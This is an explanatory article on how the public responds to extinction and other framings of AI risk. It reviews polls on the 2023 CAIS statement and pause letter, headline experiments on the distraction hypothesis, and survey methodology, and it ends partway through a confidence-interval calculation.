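# Extinction and Other Framings of AI Risk: What Message Tests, Experiments and Polls Show

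## The 2023 extinction warnings and the ways a message can be tested

The extinction framing of AI risk presents the possible end of humanity as the main reason to worry about artificial intelligence (AI). In communication research, a frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Other frames for AI include job loss, misuse by criminals, national security and harm to children. The extinction frame had circulated among AI researchers for years before it reached a general audience in the spring of 2023, when two nonprofits published warnings within ten weeks of each other. Campaigners and social scientists have disagreed ever since about how it affected the people who heard it.

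### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The earlier text was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's page counts 31,810 signatures. The letter gives several reasons in a single paragraph: propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilization. It does not use the word "extinction".

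On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

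The letter called for a pause and cited many dangers, whereas the statement named only extinction and called for no specific action. This difference matters when measuring their effects, because a person can endorse the statement and oppose a pause, or want a pause because of jobs and think extinction absurd.

*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted on the day of release, said the organizers hoped to move AI extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of positions a public figure can hold without seeming extreme. But the Center for AI Safety's press release also presented the statement as affirming what the public already felt, and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. If the poll was accurate, much of the audience held that belief before the statement appeared.

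### Three claims about the effect

Some people claim that the warnings persuaded the public, meaning that the warnings changed people's beliefs or their support for policies. People make this claim whenever a new poll finds widespread fear. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans now believe AI leaders who say the technology could destroy humanity.

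A rival claim is that the warnings put people off, or at least left them unmoved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent extinction messages had not led large numbers of people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their explanation was that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also noted that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the letter and the statement.

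Others see polarization, meaning a widening gap between groups, usually political parties. Their figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives.

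These claims can all be true at once. A message could make liberals more afraid, leave conservatives no more afraid than before, and lead no one in either group to write to a senator.

### The competing frames

The sample sentences in this table are invented.

| Frame | What the message puts first | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could end humanity | "AI could kill every person on Earth." |
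| Loss of control | AI systems may act beyond human control | "Soon nobody may be able to switch these systems off." |
| Misuse | People could use AI to cause mass harm | "A terrorist group could use AI to design a deadly virus." |
| National security | A rival state could gain an advantage | "If China builds the most powerful AI first, our military loses its lead." |
| Job loss | AI could replace workers | "AI could take your job before you can train for another." |
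| Harm to children | AI products can hurt the young | "Companies are selling your children chatbots that pose as friends." |

Job loss, harm to children, bias and misinformation are near-term harms, meaning that people already suffer them or expect to soon. "Existential risk" is broader than extinction because it also covers outcomes in which people survive but suffer a severe and permanent loss of power.

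The frames overlap. A pandemic engineered with AI's help is misuse, but if it killed everyone it would also be extinction. A system that escapes its makers' control may threaten the species or only wreck a company's servers. In ordinary speech, people blur these categories. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers both bad actors with powerful tools and machines that escape human control. Some critics insist on the distinction. An essay in Noema, for example, treats mass death from misuse of AI separately from extinction by a rogue system.

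A message's label is less informative than its wording. When a study finds that "misuse" beats "extinction", the two messages may also differ in who is to blame, how soon the harm comes and how many people die, and any of these differences could explain the result.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report that a message "worked" may have measured any of the following.

- Agreement is assent to a proposition. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the CAIS sentence and 26 percent disagreed. Many of the objectors that the organization later questioned thought other threats more pressing, or disliked the comparison with nuclear war. As the researchers point out, such people might still support action to reduce the risk.
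- Perceived likelihood is the chance that a person gives to an event. It is distinct from how bad the event would be. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, began with a question about what AI would "cause or be capable of causing", realized that it might mix the two, and then asked about likelihood and impact separately.
- Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.
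- Policy support is approval of a particular measure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.
- Action is something a person does, at some cost in time or money. Hoes and Gilardi treated support for a petition and signing it as two separate outcomes.

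Worry does not fit neatly under any of the five, and questions about it produce some of the highest percentages. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from about the same time found only 33 percent who saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can be concerned about it and still not call the risk high.

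An invented example illustrates how a message can change one outcome but not another. A researcher recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half to read a short warning that AI could cause human extinction and half to read a text of the same length about national parks. Afterward, 37 percent of those who read the warning say extinction from AI is likely this century, compared with 30 percent of the others. When participants pick the country's three most important problems from a list of twelve, 6 percent of each group include AI.

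The message raised perceived likelihood by 7 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each half, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Salience did not change, and the sample is large enough that a true shift of more than about 2 points is unlikely. A campaigner could truthfully report that the warning persuades people, while an opponent could truthfully report that it left AI near the bottom of the list. An official deciding which bill to take up would probably care more about the salience result.

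The average may also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the participants are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 30 percent of each party call extinction likely without the warning. If the warning raises that share to 44 percent among Democrats and leaves it at 30 percent among Republicans, the overall rise is still 7 points, but the parties now differ by 14 points. The experiment would then be evidence of both persuasion and polarization.

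### What each kind of study can establish

A poll records how a sample of people answered one wording of a question on certain days. With a good sample, the answers come close to those of the whole population, and a pollster who repeats the question can detect a trend. The cause of the trend is harder to identify, because many things happen between two polls. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million in May 2024, and attributes the difference mostly to timing. American opinion had turned against data centers, the large computing plants on which AI runs, in February and March 2026, so Coxon addressed an audience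 that was already angry. The view count doesn't show how many people changed their minds, and any poll taken that autumn would reflect the combined effects of the post, the data centers and electricity bills.

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign messages by chance, so the groups are similar on average in age, politics, prior opinion and even traits nobody measured. Differences in their answers can therefore be attributed to the messages. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in all. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Comparing the existential-threat group with the control group shows the effect of reading those headlines rather than none, while a comparison with the immediate-harm group shows whether a campaigner would do better with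 the other headlines. The results apply to those headlines and those readers. They do not measure the effect of three years of news coverage, in which people see a warning many times, along with the replies to it.

In a pre-post study, the same people answer the same question before and after a message, often with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study of this kind from a Harvard book talk, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. This is decent evidence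 that opinions shifted during the evening but weak evidence about the public, since these people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and arrived with a median estimate of around 50 percent. Without a second audience at a different talk, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of spending an hour on the subject and answering the same question twice.

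A study can combine the two designs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 815 people to read one of five packets of articles and questioned them before and after. Four packets were neutral explainers. The fifth, which they labeled "Doomsday", warned of catastrophic harm and shifted its readers' views substantially. Everyone answered questions twice, so repetition alone cannot explain a change that appears mainly among readers of one packet. Repetition may do little harm anyway. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a 2021 study in which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking beforehand makes estimates more precise without biasing them.

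### Demand effects, online panels and fading

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Guessing is easy for someone who has just read five headlines about AI catastrophe. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the experimenter expected. This information did not change the effects. Even paying people to answer as the researcher wished did not reliably produce a demand effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concluded from a review of the evidence that good design normally solves the problem.

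The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays a less reassuring explanation of the same result from a researcher named Sood, who suggests that participants fail to please the experimenter because they are barely paying attention. Inattentive readers would also absorb less of the message, so the measured effects would be too small. In any case, the result does not extend to a lecture hall. Kestin and Soares concede that their audience may have felt social pressure to report higher risks, which anonymous polling reduces but cannot remove.

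Most experiments on AI messages recruit through online panels, pools of people who take surveys for pay. Hoes and Gilardi used one called Prolific and balanced their samples for ideology and gender. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but paid volunteers who spend a lot of time online may react more or less strongly to a text about AI than other people would. A newer worry is that some respondents are AI programs. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Sean Westwood built an autonomous AI respondent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he had overstated the case. A journal rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific, so the question remains open. It matters more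 for surveys from 2026 than for the Hoes and Gilardi experiments, which date from the first half of 2024.

The effect of a message can also fade. Researchers usually ask their questions minutes after the message, when it is fresh and nothing has contradicted it, and Hou and colleagues measured only these immediate changes. To learn whether a 7-point rise lasts, researchers have to question the same people again days or weeks later. An effect that has faded by then is of little use to a campaign trying to win a later election.

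Campaigners also commonly use forced-choice tests and focus groups. In a forced-choice test, respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set. This ranks the messages but does not measure whether any of them changed people's minds. In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a handful of people, which can reveal the reasons for a reaction but not how many people in the country share it.

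## What people answer when a poll asks about extinction

In 2023 and 2024, several teams showed samples of Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and asked whether they agreed. Agreement ranged from about 40 to 70 percent.

### One sentence, several percentages

The think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement's release. Of these, 59 percent agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. The researchers also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, varying which question came first. The results were similar, with 58 percent in support and 22 percent opposed.

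In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether they agreed with the sentence. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 70 percent did. The following year the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same sentence, and Kestin and Soares report that about 40 percent agreed. Random error is roughly 3 points for the voters and 6 for the students, so chance cannot explain the gap of about 30 points.

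The gap between 59 and 70 percent may come mostly from the answer options. Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, and about one in eight did. Among those who took a side, 69 percent agreed, almost exactly AIPI's figure. AIPI's announcement gives only the share who agreed, but if YouGov offered no middle option, that alone could explain the difference. Many people were also undecided in Britain, where Public First, a London research firm, found that 48 percent of the public agreed with the same wording and only 12 percent disagreed. Both shares were lower than in the United States, and four in five of the British respondents who took a side agreed. At Harvard, where 40 percent agreed, many students could also have been undecided, but Kestin and Soares report no figure for disagreement.

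The polls also sampled different groups of people. Rethink Priorities estimated that people aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group, which fits the Harvard result. But it also estimated that a majority of that age group supported the statement, so youth explains only part of the students' low figure. At Kestin and Soares's book talk at Harvard, 93 percent of the 89 people they tracked agreed with the statement before the talk began. That is more than 50 points higher than in the general survey of Harvard students, but only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and the audience was made up of members of the public who had chosen to spend an evening on AI extinction.

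Pollsters weight, or adjust, their results when a sample does not resemble the population. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, the paid panel, and set no quotas, so its raw sample could have had too many graduates or too few retirees. To correct for this, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then applied those estimates to census counts of each type of person. If older people without degrees are rare on Prolific, for example, the researchers estimate their answers from the few who took part and from similar respondents, then count the group at its true share of the population. A second method, which also took account of how often people use the internet, gave nearly the same results. Neither method covers people who are never online. The recruits knew only that they were taking "A survey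 about current attitudes", so an interest in AI is unlikely to have drawn them in.

All of these polls present the sentence without a counterargument, which probably raises agreement. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 about the proposed pause in AI research, it told people that some technology leaders opposed the idea, and 51 percent supported a pause. YouGov had recently found 58 to 61 percent support, mostly with questions that mentioned no opposition. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, included both kinds of question. Three bare statements about controlling AI, such as a call for a guaranteed "off switch", drew 82 to 86 percent agreement, while six policy questions that gave the case for and against drew 55 to 70 percent support. The questions also differed in subject, so the missing counterargument is not the only possible cause. Still, the CAIS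 statement would probably get less than 59 percent agreement if people heard an objection first.

### Why some people disagreed

In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. It sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count under more than one theme.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | The kind of thing people wrote |
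|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change or war is more pressing |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI may do harm, but it will not end humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | The danger is decades away, if it comes at all |
| Control | 8.8% | Humans program AI and can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| Not capable | 5% | Computers have no feelings or will of their own |
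| Science fiction | 2.9% | The worry comes from movies |

The most common objection, raised by about 123 of the 1,101 people, was that something else mattered more. About 80 denied that AI would cause extinction. Many of the 123 named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Others objected to the comparison it does make, and one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Among objectors, 43 percent of younger people and 28 percent of older people cited other priorities. Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and wants a larger study to confirm it.

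The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows an audience how large the danger is, and without it some people might think "AI risk" means job loss. But it also leads people to judge whether AI belongs with them, which is a problem partly because "alongside" is ambiguous. A reader can take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same general class, or only that it deserves some place on a long list. Someone who rejects the first meaning may tick "disagree" even though they accept the third. Because everyone read the same sentence, we can't tell from the comments whether the comparison loses more support than it gains. Finding out would take an experiment in which some people see the statement without the comparison.

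The researchers also warn against taking the comments at face value. People often do not know why they hold an opinion, and when asked, they may give a reason that sounds sensible. Someone who finds the idea of AI extinction silly could write that climate change is more urgent. Others may have several reasons but mention only one, so answering it would not persuade them. The sample was also small and unweighted, and the median age of the objectors was 30. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to which objections are common and should not be treated as national figures.

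### Everyday worry and the odds of extinction

People can agree with a poll statement without having thought about it beforehand, so Rethink Priorities also asked how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. In April 2023, 72 percent worried only a little or not at all, 21 percent a fair amount, and fewer than 10 percent a lot or more. In the June poll, taken just after the CAIS statement had been in the news, 68 percent worried only a little or not at all. Worry had risen somewhat by the summer of 2024, but *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) still found that 60 percent of 4,890 adults worried only a little or not at all.

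A YouGov poll from spring 2023 seemed more alarming, with 46 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" can describe how anxious people feel as well as how likely or how bad they think the event is.

In the same YouGov poll, 44 percent of respondents thought extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely, but the question had no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". People who call extinction likely may therefore be thinking of the distant future, which would make it easier not to worry about it day to day.

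Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 42 percent, pandemics by 8 percent and AI by 4 percent, the lowest share for any of the five specific dangers listed. About seven weeks later, a majority of a similar sample agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention without being the most likely one, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show how few people consider AI the most likely cause. In Britain, Rethink Priorities likewise found that the public was far less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

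In June the researchers asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Ten people would produce roughly the same three figures if they answered 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 80 percent. A headline that the public sees "a one in four chance" would describe none of the ten very well. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not fully grasp what their percentages imply, and the answer format, whether sliders or buttons, can change the numbers they give.

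Embarrassment could also distort the answers, since some people may fear looking unhinged if they say AI could kill everyone. People are usually willing to report what others think even when they hide their own view, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents in April to guess what share of the population thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13 percent and the average was 18 percent, while 9 percent of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own view, but it is just as possible that they overestimated how worried others were.

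### A quarter of voters in 2026

By 2026, far more people had heard the case that AI could cause human extinction. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June that year. Its article on the poll, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), reports that 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

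If 27 percent of voters expect extinction and 25 percent expect it without prioritizing AI, only about 2 percent do both. Since 6 percent prioritize AI, the other 4 percent do not think extinction is likely and presumably care about something else, such as jobs. So about 7 percent of voters who think extinction is likely rank AI in their top two issues, compared with about 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but they appear to be close. Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem only slightly more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

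However, "don't care" is too strong, because the list has only two places, and a voter who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, counts as not caring. AI still ranks fairly low on longer lists. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* reports polling in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. It rose from a very low base, since AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed earlier surveys, found that fewer than 1 percent of people called AI the most important political issue.

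### Extinction beside other harms

Comparing polls from different firms is risky because the polls differ in so many ways. A single poll that asks about several harms avoids part of this problem, since the same people answer every question. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes one such poll, conducted by Yahoo News/YouGov in October 2025 with 1,770 adults. Sixty-three percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to advance beyond human control, and 53 percent thought the same about AI destroying humanity. Evidently some people expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

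AIPI's July 2023 poll shows a similar gradient. Seventy-six percent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and more believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. AIPI's announcement gives the second figure as 83 percent in one place and 86 percent in another.

Misuse worries people more than extinction does. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Quinnipiac also asked about people using AI to harm others, and Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, summarized the result by saying that Americans are "much more worried" about this. A message about misuse would not necessarily change more minds than one about extinction, since people who already fear misuse may not become much more worried. Jobs are also prominent in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*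 (2026), which reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, asking about both extinction and policy. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A Russian report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none. The often-repeated total of 63 percent includes people who saw a moderate risk. Without them the total is 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who saw a "high risk" in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll.

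In Politico's sample, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. At least 15 percent of adults saw a moderate or greater risk of extinction but did not choose a pause. That minimum assumes that every supporter of a pause saw that much risk.

The table lists the main extinction questions. The percentages range from 9 to 76, and much of that range comes from differences in the time span each question covers and the strength of the claim people are asked to endorse.

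| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| AIPI, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% believe it |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | AI destroys humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
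| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Blaze | AI destroys humanity | 37% significant risk or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

### Shallow belief or nothing to be done

There are two common explanations for why so many people call extinction likely but so few rank AI as the top issue. One is that people have barely considered the question and make up an answer when a pollster asks. The other is that they believe what they say but see nothing they can do about it, so they get on with their lives.

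Answers vary with the wording, as they would if the belief were shallow. In October 2025 the Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and about seven months later The Argument found 27 percent. Differences in samples and questions are a more plausible cause than half of those believers changing their minds in that time, and a firmly held belief would not depend so heavily on such differences. Some answers may not be forecasts at all. TPM's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the Politico result as a reminder of how deeply negative opinion about AI is, and a respondent who dislikes AI may pick the gloomiest answer to express that dislike.

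People's answers about extinction are related to their other opinions about AI, and we would expect little connection if they formed those answers on the spot. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more inclined to support a pause in AI research. The link with support for a federal regulator was weaker and less reliable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that perceived risk predicted support both for slowing AI and for banning some of it. A general distrust of technology could produce both the fear and the wish for a ban, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other, but they are evidence against people answering at random.

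The evidence for powerlessness is weaker. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. It suggested that people may feel they have more control over ordinary harms such as job loss than over extinction, and so spend more time thinking about how to adapt to them. It also offered a simpler explanation, that a question about overall harm captures every worry a person has about AI and so would correlate with worry better than a question about one outcome.

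People seem to think that governments can do something about AI risk. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 65 percent of likely voters preferred a required government safety review of advanced models, while 22 percent preferred a voluntary one. Sixty-three percent chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation, but 66 percent chose regulatory guardrails over the ban. Voters may still feel that they personally cannot bring these measures about, particularly if no candidate on their ballot is offering them, but these polls did not ask about that.

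The Argument's analysts attribute the gap to timing. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. Other results fit this account. More than a fifth of the people who rejected the CAIS statement said AI was not a threat yet, and expectations of extinction more than doubled when the time frame was 50 years rather than 10. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 74 percent of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

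On the evidence so far, a loosely held belief about a distant event explains the gap better than despair does. To be more certain, pollsters would need to ask the 27 percent when they expect extinction, how sure they are and whether anything they do could affect it, then ask them again a month later.

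## Experiments comparing extinction headlines with headlines about present harms

Many critics of the 2023 extinction warnings worried mainly that they would draw concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. This argument is the distraction hypothesis. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers, and Nature's editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, wanted the doomsday talk to stop.

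Psychologists call a more general version of this idea the "finite pool of worry". On this view, people have limited emotional resources, so worry about one threat leaves less for another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about the climate had fallen. Respondents even considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

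Extinction and bias are both dangers of the same technology, unlike a virus and a warming climate. Reading that AI could kill everyone may make someone care less about biased hiring software, or it may make them distrust AI in general and so care more.

### Three experiments in five months

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis with the headline experiments introduced earlier. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 on 13 June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

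The researchers took real headlines, along with the short texts that introduced the articles, and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times. Real headlines about extinction and about bias may come from different newspapers, and one set may be more lurid than the other. Using a single style makes it more likely that any difference in the answers comes from the subject of the headlines.

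The researchers also preregistered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This prevents a team from presenting a result it happened to find as one it had predicted. The three studies had 69 preregistered hypotheses in total, including the distraction hypothesis in each study.

### Capability, likelihood and impact

Participants rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 used the "cause or be capable of causing" question, which Hoes and Gilardi call a measure of capability. Study 2 replaced it with separate questions about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three questions.

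The answers can differ widely. A biologist might think AI quite capable of helping someone design a deadly virus, think it unlikely that anyone will do so in the next ten years, and expect millions of deaths if someone did. A message could change one of these judgments without changing the others. The distraction hypothesis does not specify which should fall, but impact is a natural candidate, since a biased hiring decision may look minor beside the end of humanity.

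In Study 3, people rated existential risks well below immediate risks on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally on impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi sums up the findings by saying that people are "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. The ratings support the narrower conclusion that people consider present harms more likely and AI more capable of causing them.

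The ten-year limit on the likelihood question probably contributed to the gap, since people consider extinction more likely over longer periods, as they did in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll. The equal ratings on impact are odd, because everyone dying is worse than a wave of job losses. People may have been unsure what a "significant" impact meant, or they may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, which would leave little room to rate extinction higher.

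### Effects on existential and immediate concerns

The table gives the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with people who read none. Each effect (β) is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in points on the scale. An effect of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 readers moved up by one point and the rest did not change.

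| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect (β) | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | 0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | 0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | 0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
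| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. But a team that tests 69 hypotheses at that threshold can expect three or four significant results by chance if every hypothesis is false. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests, so each result needs stronger evidence to count as significant.

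The existential-risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential catastrophe. In both studies that measured this on a five-point scale, the effect was about a quarter of a point and remained after the adjustment. The evidence on the ten-point scale was weaker. The increase there was 0.31 points, about 3 percent of the scale's range, compared with 6 or 7 percent for the five-point results.

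The article's text gives no comparable figures for the perceived likelihood or impact of existential risks. Its strongest evidence of persuasion therefore comes from the capability question, which the researchers suspected of mixing two judgments. Some readers may have concluded that AI could end humanity without thinking it any more likely to do so within ten years.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only one of the six, the rise in capability in Study 1, remained significant after the adjustment. Study 3 found a smaller rise that did not. The six estimates are also not independent, since four come from the same experiment. They are weak evidence that existential-risk headlines may make people slightly more wary of AI in general.

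The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. Critics had feared this sort of change. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but counting this as no effect would be a mistake, because evidence just above the threshold is almost as strong as evidence just below it. In the same study, the headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, although that result weakened a lot after adjustment. Readers may therefore have come to see biased software as more common but less serious, with little change in how much it concerned them overall.

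### What the non-significant results can rule out

The fall in perceived impact did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, far from significant. This doesn't prove that there is no effect, because a study can miss an effect too small for it to detect. For example, almost any headline experiment with 20 participants would find nothing significant, even if headlines matter.

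A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. We can estimate one from the two figures in the table.

1. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants.
2. Dividing 0.11 by 0.755 gives a standard error of about 0.146 points.
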